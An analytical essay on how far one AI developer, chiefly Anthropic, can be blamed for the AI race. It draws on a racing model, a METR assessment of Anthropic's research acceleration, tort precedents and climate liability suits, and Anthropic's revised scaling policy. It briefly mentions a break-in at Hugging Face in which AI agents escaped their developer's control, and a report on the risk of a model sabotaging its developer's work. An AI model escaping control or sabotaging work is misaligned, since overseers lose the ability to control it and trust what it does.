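Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds danger, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en). Additional teams lower the level of safety because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

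The table below applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ set to 1.

| Teams | e = 1, no capabilities known | e = 1, all known | e = 0.5, no capabilities known | e = 0.5, all known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |

An extra team makes disaster more likely in every column, but the size of the increase varies. A third team adds 33 percentage points when enmity is moderate and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It adds only 8 when enmity is high and every team's capability is known to all. Extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters far more than cutting corners. With µ (the relative importance of skill) at 5 and e (enmity) at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak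 team rarely beats four others.

Frontier developers know a good deal about one another, so the scenario in which all capabilities are known is probably the most realistic. The most capable team always wins in this scenario, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the risk of disaster is 70%. If the second team dropped out and the third were 0.6 behind the leader, the risk would fall to 40%. A close follower can therefore endanger everyone without building anything dangerous itself. But if the third team were 0.35 behind, the risk would fall only to 65%, so one company's withdrawal matters most when it is the leader's only close competitor.

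Armstrong and colleagues used no data, and their probabilities are far too stylised to be forecasts. The teams in their model are equally hostile and care about safety only because a disaster would hurt them too. None of them can publish a safety technique or lobby for a law. The model therefore cannot be used to test Amodei's claim that a careful company improves its rivals, though it gives him reason to worry about how close the companies are. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) raises the further worry that one side's racing makes its opponents more likely to race.

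### How fast Anthropic is moving

The best outside evidence about a single developer's pace comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, its staff studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, they judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

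That estimate is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The public evidence is mainly scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. These scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Anthropic's progress may look faster now partly because it was slow before. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

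METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the current speedup came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly to assist people rather than to work alone. This supports the Center for AI Safety's complaint that Anthropic is pushing towards recursive self-improvement, but not that it is pushing harder than anyone else, because METR did not measure the other companies in the same way.

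In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

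METR's figures describe how fast Anthropic is moving. A company could double its pace without affecting its rivals, or frighten them into hurrying while making no progress itself. To judge Anthropic's net effect on the danger, one would also want to know how much of its computing power goes to safety. METR had planned to check this, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that part of the study midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

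Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, Anthropic knows things that would speed up its rivals, and keeping them secret reduces its effect on the race. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how large that effect could be.

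### What rivals did in response

The clearest example of one AI company hurrying another is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times reported within weeks that Google's management had declared a "code red", and later that Google planned to speed up product reviews and reconsider how much risk it would accept. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". Bard's first advertisement contained a false claim about a space telescope.

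Google had already built a capable chatbot but had been reluctant to release it. ChatGPT therefore seems to have affected when and how carefully Google released a chatbot more than whether it would release one at all. Anthropic's defenders can point to the company's conduct in the same period. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race, but the race sped up anyway a few months later.

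There is no equally direct evidence of how Anthropic has affected its rivals' plans. It released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI and Google released similar tools within about four months. The timing suggests that they were responding to Anthropic, but writing code was an obvious use for these models, and Microsoft's GitHub had been selling an AI coding assistant since 2022. Stronger evidence would require internal documents or testimony like the reports about Google.

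Rivals can also learn directly from a leader's models through distillation. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 teaching a model to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples from a much larger OpenAI model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

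Those numbers come from the accuser, and they measure the developers' effort rather than their gains. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that small models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style but little of its knowledge. But in January 2025, DeepSeek trained several smaller models on output from its reasoning model, R1, and they became much better at mathematics. Distillation probably helps followers catch up, so a company that advances the frontier can speed up the developers it is trying to keep behind. This is one of Zarkesh's complaints about Anthropic.

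Public estimates of the gap between the companies are rough. Amodei has an interest in saying his American rivals are only a few months away, since that makes his own delay look more generous. But if he is roughly right and the leading company left the race, the others could soon reach the point where it stopped. If METR is also right, a three-month lead at Anthropic's current pace represents about as much progress as a six-month lead did before.

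### What one company has to answer for

A company's own accidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and its decisions to skip precautions are the easiest to attribute to it. The risk of a much worse accident with its models can be attributed to it in the same way, although nobody can reliably quantify that risk.

Critics who blame a company for a rival's haste need evidence that the rival was reacting to that company. They have such evidence against OpenAI for the winter of 2022–23. The case against Anthropic relies more on inference from its speed, its position near the front and the timing of other companies' products. This evidence makes it likely that Anthropic has accelerated the race, but does not show whether it did so by weeks or by a year, or whether the acceleration outweighs any good influence on its rivals' safety practices.

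Blaming Anthropic for all the danger of the race would be like charging company A with all ten points when its withdrawal would remove only one. But the fact that others would carry on doesn't show that Anthropic makes no difference. It would make no difference only if its rivals were just as fast and careful without it, and under no less pressure. WPXI reported that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "substantial". If slowing down by six weeks contributes substantially to safety, speeding up the race by six weeks contributes substantially to the danger, so he can hardly say that a few months don't matter.

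## How law divides responsibility among many contributors

Courts have long had to decide who pays when several parties contributed to a harm and nobody can tell how much of it each one caused. Most of their answers come from tort law, which makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause. The person suing normally has to prove that the defendant caused her injury. Judges have made some exceptions where that rule would let every wrongdoer escape liability.

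### The two hunters

In November 1945, Charles Summers was hunting quail in California with Harold Tice and a companion named Simonson. When a bird flew up, both men fired towards Summers from 75 yards away, although they knew where he was. One pellet from one of their guns hit his eye, but nobody could find out whose gun it was, so Summers could not show that either man had probably injured him.

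In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California held both men liable. Both had been careless, and together they had left Summers to work out which of them had hit him. If each could escape liability by blaming the other, Summers would get nothing. The court therefore shifted the burden of proof to the two men, and neither could show that he hadn't caused the injury.

Each man was liable for all of the damage, under a rule called *joint and several liability*. The victim may collect the full amount from any one defendant, though only once, and the defendants settle their shares among themselves. If Tice had no money, Simonson would have to pay everything. Many American states now restrict the rule, partly because it can be harsh on a wealthy defendant who was only slightly at fault.

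### Identical pills from 200 companies

Judith Sindell had a malignant tumour removed and blamed DES, a synthetic hormone that her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula. A generation later, neither Sindell nor the companies could find out which of them had made the pills her mother took.

The rule from the hunting case did not quite fit *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), because both possible shooters had been in court, while the company that made Sindell's mother's pills might not be among the few Sindell had sued. The Supreme Court of California therefore devised *market-share liability*. If a claimant sues the makers of a substantial share of the drug her mother might have taken, each company pays in proportion to its share of sales, unless it proves that it could not have made her mother's pills. A company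 with 20% of the market would pay $200,000 of a $1 million award. The majority reasoned that each company would end up paying for roughly the harm its own pills had done.

Three of the seven judges dissented, objecting that a company might have to pay even though it had very probably played no part in the claimant's injury. Some states have since rejected market-share liability, but New York's highest court extended it in 1989. The court ruled that a DES maker could not escape liability by proving that a particular mother had not taken its pills, because the company had still put the public at risk.

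Sindell also argued that the companies had acted together, since they relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing. The court disagreed because it thought this was ordinary behaviour in any industry, and that treating it as a joint plan would make almost every manufacturer liable for its competitors' defective products. It contrasted the drug makers with drag racers, who can be liable for each other's crashes because they encourage each other. If AI developers cut their safety tests because their rivals did, an American court would probably see this as imitation too, unless the developers had at least a tacit understanding to cut the tests.

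The judges also discussed a case in which thirteen children, injured by blasting caps in twelve separate accidents, sued the six companies that made up nearly the whole American industry. In 1972, a federal court in New York was willing to treat the six as jointly controlling the risk, because they had all left warnings off the caps and had handed some of their safety work to a trade association. The court cautioned that a rule that was fair for five or ten producers might be unfair for a great many small ones. The United States has about as many frontier AI developers as it had blasting-cap makers, and several of these developers belong to a safety association called the Frontier Model Forum. If they adopted a weak common standard through the forum, this case would be a better precedent than Sindell.

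### The tugs without radios

Companies often defend themselves by saying that they did what everyone else in their business did. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known answer to this defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow. Radio forecasts had warned of strengthening winds, and four other tows had taken shelter. The two tugs' masters did not hear the forecasts because their personal radios were not working.

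Only one shipping line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner had not departed from any custom. Hand held it liable anyway. He wrote that common practice is usually good evidence of what is prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug towing half a mile of barges badly needed the warning.

The barges were also at fault because they leaked and their pumps had failed. The court made each tug and its barge jointly liable to the owner of the lost coal. The coal's owner could recover without working out how much of the loss was due to the tug's missing radio and how much to the barge's bad pumps.

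For AI developers, then, matching the industry's usual safeguards would not be a complete defence. Hand added that where some operators already thought a device necessary, a court could say that they were right and the others too slack. If Anthropic lets outside evaluators in or holds a dangerous model back for several months, a lawyer suing one of its rivals could cite that as evidence of what a careful company does. Competitors could therefore face legal pressure to take the same precautions even if they did not want to.

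### Tracing climate damage to companies

Climate change is the closest modern comparison to the AI race, because many companies have contributed to it lawfully and over a long time. Richard Heede (2013), in *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions*, traced 63% of all industrial carbon dioxide and methane emitted between 1751 and 2010 to 90 producers, 50 of which were investor-owned companies. For years before that, people had treated the causes of climate change as too scattered to trace to anyone in particular. Heede collected the production records of large fossil fuel and cement producers, some going back to 1854, and calculated how much carbon their products contained. He subtracted the part that ended up in things like road tar and added emissions from leaks and gas flaring.

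Heede assigned the emissions to whoever extracted the fuel. He could have assigned them to the power stations and drivers that burned it, and the total would have been the same. His figures measure the extractors' contributions very well, but the decision to count those contributions requires a separate argument. Assigning responsibility for AI harms would likewise require choosing between the developers, the companies that sell them chips and the customers who pay for the models.

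Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated the economic damage from individual companies' emissions. They ran a climate model with all the world's emissions, then again without one company's. The difference was that company's contribution to warming, about 0.025°C in Chevron's case. They then estimated how much hotter this had made the five hottest days of the year in each region, and how much income people had lost as a result. Chevron's emissions very likely cost the world between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion from 1991 to 2020. The central estimate for all 111 companies studied was $28 trillion.

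Callahan and Mankin present their study as a test of but-for causation. But they estimated what would have happened without Chevron's emissions by assuming that the rest of the oil trade stayed the same. Without Chevron, people might have bought much of the same oil from Exxon, so an oil company could still argue that it was replaceable. The study is persuasive if one thinks a company should answer for the damage its own products do, even if another company would have sold them instead.

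### The farmer and the power company

In 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, sued RWE, a German power company. He feared that melting ice would make a glacial lake in the Andes burst its banks above his house. He held RWE responsible for 0.38% of global industrial emissions and asked it to pay the same share of the cost of protecting his property. That came to about €17,000, according to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*.

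He lost at first, partly because the court in Essen did not accept that RWE had caused the danger. The Higher Regional Court in Hamm heard his appeal and sent judges to Peru. It dismissed the claim in May 2025 but accepted that a large emitter could in principle have to pay for damage on the other side of the world.

RWE had argued that its 0.38% contribution was too small to matter. The court replied that a contribution must be compared with the others, and that RWE was among the world's largest single emitters. RWE also said that its power stations had permits. The court held that lawful conduct can still interfere with somebody's property, and that a permit from the German state did not oblige a man in Peru to tolerate the danger. It also held that RWE could not plead ignorance, because a company of its size should have known about the greenhouse effect by the mid-1960s. According to a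 translation of the court's announcement in EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025), the presiding judge rejected the warning that everyone would now be able to sue everyone, explaining that one person's emissions are too small to create liability.

Lliuya lost on the facts because the court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1%, and expected only a few centimetres of slow-moving water if it did. Verfassungsblog's *Success Without Victory* (2025) criticises the experts for leaving out rockfalls and for projecting past data forward without allowing for further warming. It adds that other German courts are free to disagree with the ruling, though they tend to take such decisions into account.

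Courts have since reached different decisions. In December 2025, a Swiss court agreed to hear a suit by four Indonesian islanders against the cement company Holcim, as Morgan Lewis' *German Federal Court of Justice Sets Limits on Private Law Climate Lawsuits* (2026) notes. In March 2026, Germany's highest civil court refused to order BMW and Mercedes-Benz to stop selling petrol and diesel cars after October 2030. Verfassungsblog's *The BMW and Mercedes Climate Cases* (2026) explains that the judges found no law giving each company a carbon budget and thought such choices belonged to the legislature. The same article describes a Dutch appeal court's ruling that Shell has a duty to cut its emissions whatever its competitors do, though the court found no scientific consensus on how large the cut should be.

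Few climate suits have succeeded anywhere, and by May 2025 none had made a company pay damages for its part in global warming, according to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025). Legislators can also bar such claims, as New Zealand did in August 2026 with what Verfassungsblog (2026) calls the first national law of its kind.

### What carries over to AI developers

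The Hamm court's way of judging size would count against every frontier developer, because there are so few that none could be considered a minor contributor. The court's treatment of permits would also make it harder for a developer to defend itself on the ground that no law prohibited what it did.

But a court would find it hard to go further, because the worst harms people fear from the race have not happened, and tort law mostly compensates people for injuries they have already suffered. Lliuya could sue in advance only because German law lets property owners act against a looming threat, and the court thought a 1% risk over 30 years was too low to count as one. Applied literally, that test would also dismiss a 1% risk of human extinction. The test was designed for threats to property and is a poor guide to dangers of that size, but judges have few others. The groups that sued five AI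 developers in November 2026 will face this difficulty if they rely on a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

There is also no equivalent of a tonne of carbon. A tonne warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, so tonnes are a reasonable basis for dividing a bill. The computing power used in training is measurable, but a small, careless project may be more dangerous than a large, careful one. Market share is no better, because a company can frighten its rivals into hurrying before it has sold anything. (A Shapley value would divide the risk neatly, but only if someone could first say how dangerous every combination of companies would be.)

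Finally, the law encourages competition. If Google skips a safety test because OpenAI has released a better model, and Google's model then injures someone, the victim has an ordinary claim against Google. To win against OpenAI, she would have to persuade a court that OpenAI wronged her by releasing a good product. The DES and hunting cases would not help her, because they deal with uncertainty about who caused an injury, and she would know that Google's model injured her.

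### Proposals, bills and suits

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, proposed making AI developers pay for the risk of disasters that have not happened yet. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he notes that no company could pay for a large enough disaster, and that courts might not survive to order payment. He calls such risks uninsurable. A developer that expects never to pay for them has too little financial reason to prevent them. Weil would therefore have courts charge the developer for these risks when a smaller accident reveals that it was taking them.

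Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, an expected loss of $1 billion. The same flaw also creates a 1 in 10 chance of a lesser accident that does $50 million of damage. If the lesser accident happens, a court following Weil's proposal would award the victims $50 million plus $10 billion in punitive damages. The developer then faces a 1 in 10 chance of paying $10 billion in punitive damages, an expected payment of $1 billion, which equals the expected loss from the disaster. Weil would also make developers liable for some accidents even if they had been careful, and require them to carry insurance.

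The proposal is meant for warnings like the break-in at Hugging Face, in which the agents did limited damage but escaped their developer's control. Its obvious weakness is that the award depends on a probability nobody can estimate well. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in this example they are 200 times as large. But like a fine for racing, the proposal would give every developer a reason to slow down, regardless of what its rivals did. Each developer would pay only for the danger of its own models, though, and not for the haste it provokes in rivals.

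Legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. In 2025, a Rhode Island bill proposed holding developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the model. US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over defective AI systems as they can over other products. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which would protect developers who publish enough about their models from some suits over professionals' use of their systems. The European Commission dropped a proposed directive that would have made it easier to prove that an AI company's fault had caused an injury, but the EU's revised product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. All of these measures concern harm that a particular system does to identifiable people.

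Competition can still matter in a suit against one company. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They allege that the company squeezed the safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a week to launch it a day before a Google event. OpenAI denies causing his death. If the allegation about testing is true, pressure from Google would explain OpenAI's haste but, under the reasoning in the tugboat case, would not excuse it. A court can therefore hold a company responsible for how it responded to competition without deciding who started it.

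### Liability and blame

The amount a court orders someone to pay is a poor measure of blame. In Sindell's case, the judges relied partly on the drug companies' ability to insure against injuries and spread the cost among their customers. Simonson would have had to pay more if Tice had gone bankrupt, even though he would have been no more to blame.

The courts' answers to defendants' excuses are more useful to a moral critic. A defendant with a lot of money at stake has good reason to argue that its share was tiny, that it broke no law or that everyone else did the same. Judges have found that none of these arguments is always sufficient, and their reasons do not depend on technicalities. But the hunters had to clear themselves only because the court had already found both of them careless. A critic who wants Anthropic to prove that it did not make the race worse must first show that the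 company failed to take reasonable care, which is much of what Anthropic and its critics disagree about.

Legal liability also depends a great deal on luck. If a witness had seen whose pellet hit Summers, only that man would have had to pay for the injury, although the other had fired just as carelessly. Similarly, if two AI developers took the same unjustified risk and only one had an accident, the victims could sue only that company. A critic could fairly blame both, even before the accident.

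## When criticism of a single company is fair

A critic can blame a company without proving a case in court, so the limits on public criticism have to come mostly from ethics. Aristotle thought that people can escape blame if they acted in ignorance or if somebody forced them. Modern writers keep both excuses and add conditions about what the alternatives would have cost and whether the critic is consistent. For a company accused over the AI race, this suggests five questions:

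- Did the company know of the risk, or would it have known if it had looked?
- Did it control the part of the harm for which the critic blames it?
- Could it have acted differently at a cost it could bear?
- Did it do something worse than take part, such as break a commitment, mislead people or work against rules it had called for?
- Does the critic judge its rivals by the same standard?

A company deserves blame for a collectively produced harm only if it knew enough about the harm, controlled its own part in it and had a bearable alternative. Breaking a promise adds to the blame, and a critic can object to that even if the company's effect on the AI race is unclear. Asking whether the critic would judge rivals by the same standard helps check that the criticism is fair.

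### What developers knew and could have done

Frontier developers can hardly claim to be unaware of the risks. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

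A developer controls its own tests, release dates, promises and lobbying, so a critic can judge those without knowing anything about the rest of the industry. A critic who blames the developer for its rivals' haste also needs evidence about those rivals.

How much a company can reasonably be expected to give up depends partly on how bad the harm might be. Publishing a safety report takes a few people several weeks, whereas leaving the field would end an AI company's business. A critic who thinks a company should have closed down has much more to prove than one who thinks it should have published a report.

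### Competitive pressure

Developers often answer that competition left them little choice. Aristotle discussed a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. No captain would do that in calm weather, but this one still chooses to, and Aristotle thought we pardon or even praise such choices depending on what was at stake. He added that some acts are so bad that no threat excuses them. Similarly, under English law, a threat of death can excuse theft but never murder, and it doesn't excuse a man who joined a violent gang when he should have foreseen that its members might threaten him.

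AI companies fare badly by these standards. Competition threatens them with lost revenue and influence, while the harm they risk includes other people's deaths. The founders of Anthropic and xAI also entered a race they could see was already under way. Competition therefore reduces their blame but doesn't remove it, and it should reduce it least when caution requires little sacrifice. If a company skips a two-day test because a rival is about to launch, the rival's launch barely excuses it. If the company could make its next model safe only by halting for two years and going bankrupt while others carried on, more of the blame would belong to the governments that let everyone carry on.

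A company may also claim that yielding to competition was the right thing to do. When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. This is weak as an excuse, because Anthropic later delayed a training run on its own. But Anthropic also argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and everyone might be less safe. To answer that argument, a critic needs evidence about what a pause would have done, since showing that Anthropic was free to pause doesn't address it.

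### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, the company still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic tested its models for dangerous abilities, such as significantly helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. If it could not show that a model was safely short of such an ability, it had to give the model stronger protection against misuse and theft. If it could provide neither that protection nor an equally good stopgap, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. It would also pause training any model at least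 as capable until its security was good enough.

A footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) contained an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. Starting with the second version, issued in 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

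Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to maintain its existing protections, report on its models' risks every three to six months, and publish a list of safety goals, which it said were not hard commitments. It now only recommended that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model.

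Under the new version, Anthropic would still delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If it was clearly the only developer with such a model, it would wait until it could argue strongly that the danger was contained, or until it lost its lead. If every competitor with such a model had strong safeguards, it would wait until its own were as good. It made no promise to delay when a careless rival was close behind, the situation that people worried about a race fear most. In April, Anthropic (2026) added in its log of later changes that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. As of July, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic still declined to follow its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

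In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. It added that politicians had come to favour competitiveness over safety, and that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet achieve the highest level of security against theft. Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

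Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's policy change at first and then warmed to it. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic probably would not have kept. They also note that the old policy discouraged the company from admitting that a model was dangerous, since the admission could force it to pause. They like the risk reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A pause would also have alarmed governments in a way that a report will not.

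Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on how firm the promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy if rivals did not make similar commitments. He concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. A commenter on the same post recalls that Anthropic's employees never described the policy as depending on what other companies did. The footnote allowing revisions is a poor defence, because Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that it had committed to reducing its own models' risks "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

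Even so, no pause was due in February. Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to keep it, which is less serious than ignoring it once a pause was due. But someone who makes a promise can't normally cancel it alone, and recruits and legislators may have relied on this one. People who believed in the policy have a stronger complaint than people who didn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is quoted by thezvi as writing that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in it.

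The timing was also awkward. On 10 February, Anthropic said that its newest model could not yet do an entry-level researcher's job, but that this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced that threshold with a higher one. If a model had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have needed security it already had and a written case that it had reduced the risk from models with bad goals to an acceptable level, so the company was not avoiding an imminent pause. It had also just published a report on the risk that its newest model might sabotage its work.

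OpenAI had written a similar exception into its safety policy in April 2025, saying that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A critic who condemns Anthropic for making its caution conditional should therefore say the same about OpenAI. The critic can fairly add that Anthropic had let people believe it had made a firmer promise, but not that it abandoned its safeguards, because it kept the ones it had.

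### Lobbying and public statements

A company that calls for regulation in public and fights it in private helps keep the AI race unregulated. But a company can sincerely want a strong law and still think a particular bill is bad. Its sincerity is easier to judge if it proposes an alternative that would restrict it just as much.

Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and submit to outside audits. OpenAI said such rules should be federal. That was consistent with Altman's testimony, but no federal law was close to passing, so without the bill California's developers would have no such rules in the meantime.

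More recently, Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts, Axios reports. Bores is not neutral, since a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose him as its first target in 2025. Brockman gave the money personally, so critics should not simply treat the fund as OpenAI's. OpenAI itself sent subpoenas that year to several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53, California's later transparency law. The company said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk, who was suing it, was funding them.

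Anthropic's record is better, since it eventually spoke well of SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, and backed SB 53, but it is still open to criticism. In July 2024 it sought changes to SB 1047 that would have stopped the state from penalising a developer before any disaster had happened. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark complained that the RAISE Act was too broad and could impose fines of millions of dollars for minor breaches.

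According to Exame, the Center for AI Safety sees a pattern: Anthropic supports rules it can already follow and resists rules that would limit its plans. SB 53 fits the pattern, since it requires developers to publish safety policies and Anthropic already had one. But Amodei has also asked for a law that would make developers wait before using a new model to build the next one. That request does not fit the pattern, because the wait would be much longer than Anthropic's own.

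Williams and Freund criticize Anthropic without guessing at its motives. Anthropic dropped its promise because it could not solve a collective problem alone. By that reasoning, it should be pushing hard for a law that binds everyone, and they think it is doing less than its own argument requires, though they allow for the political climate. On the public record, OpenAI is more open than Anthropic to the charge of opposing rules it called for, while Anthropic is more open to the charge of asking for too little.

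### Google, Meta and xAI under the same tests

In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish a safety report with every significant new model. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model at the time, without one. It published a short report about three weeks later and explained that the first release had been experimental. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its international safety pledges. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outsiders, including a British government institute, had tested the model. Google had full control over the report and could have published it on time with little effort, so competition is a poor excuse. But critics should also mention that the delay was short.

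xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and took about six weeks to publish a safety report. It had already missed its own May deadline for finishing a safety policy. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, so his company could not claim to be unaware of the danger. Its fault was of the same kind as Google's and somewhat worse.

Meta's case involves misleading people. In April 2025 it advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had submitted a special version tuned for conversation. Its announcement called this version experimental, but LMArena said Meta should have been clearer, and the downloadable version later ranked 32nd. An inflated ranking may make rivals hurry, and Meta would have lost only some publicity by being honest. Still, a misleading advertisement is a much smaller wrong than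 reckless development, and treating them as equally serious would be unfair to Meta.

None of these episodes brought as many public signatures against a company as the MisAnthropic Statement did. That does not by itself make the statement unfair. Campaigners have limited time and may pick one target, provided they would accept the same verdict on any company that behaved in the same way. (Whether it is wise to pick the company most associated with safety is a separate question.)

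### Who is placed to criticise

Philosophers call a critic's entitlement to blame someone *standing*, and a critic can lack it even when the accusation is true. G. A. Cohen, in his 2006 essay *Casting the First Stone*, described two ways of losing it. The accused may reply "you do it too", a charge of hypocrisy, or "you helped bring it about", a charge of complicity. Both replies challenge the critic's right to condemn the act, but neither shows that the accused did nothing wrong.

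R. Jay Wallace, who signed the MisAnthropic Statement, argued in 2010 that someone who blames another person commits herself to examining her own conduct by the same standard. A hypocrite exposes others to blame while shielding herself from it. In his view, this is wrong because it treats her interest in avoiding blame as more important than theirs, which violates people's equal standing.

Employees of rival companies have the most obvious difficulty criticizing a single company fairly. When xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, Boaz Barak of OpenAI called its handling of safety irresponsible, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it reckless. Barak said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, and Marks admitted that other companies' practices had problems too. Both men had standing to make this complaint because their employers had generally published such reports,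 although an OpenAI employee would have much less standing to condemn xAI for racing.

A critic's standing to blame a company depends on the charge. Guillaume Verdon wants AI to advance faster, so he is badly placed to condemn Anthropic for its speed, but he can still object if he thinks its branding is dishonest. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023 for a symbolic salary of one dollar. Readers have reason to ask whether he holds xAI to the same standard as Anthropic, though the link doesn't disqualify him. American officials who reject binding rules and then blame a company for acting without them are open to Cohen's charge of complicity.

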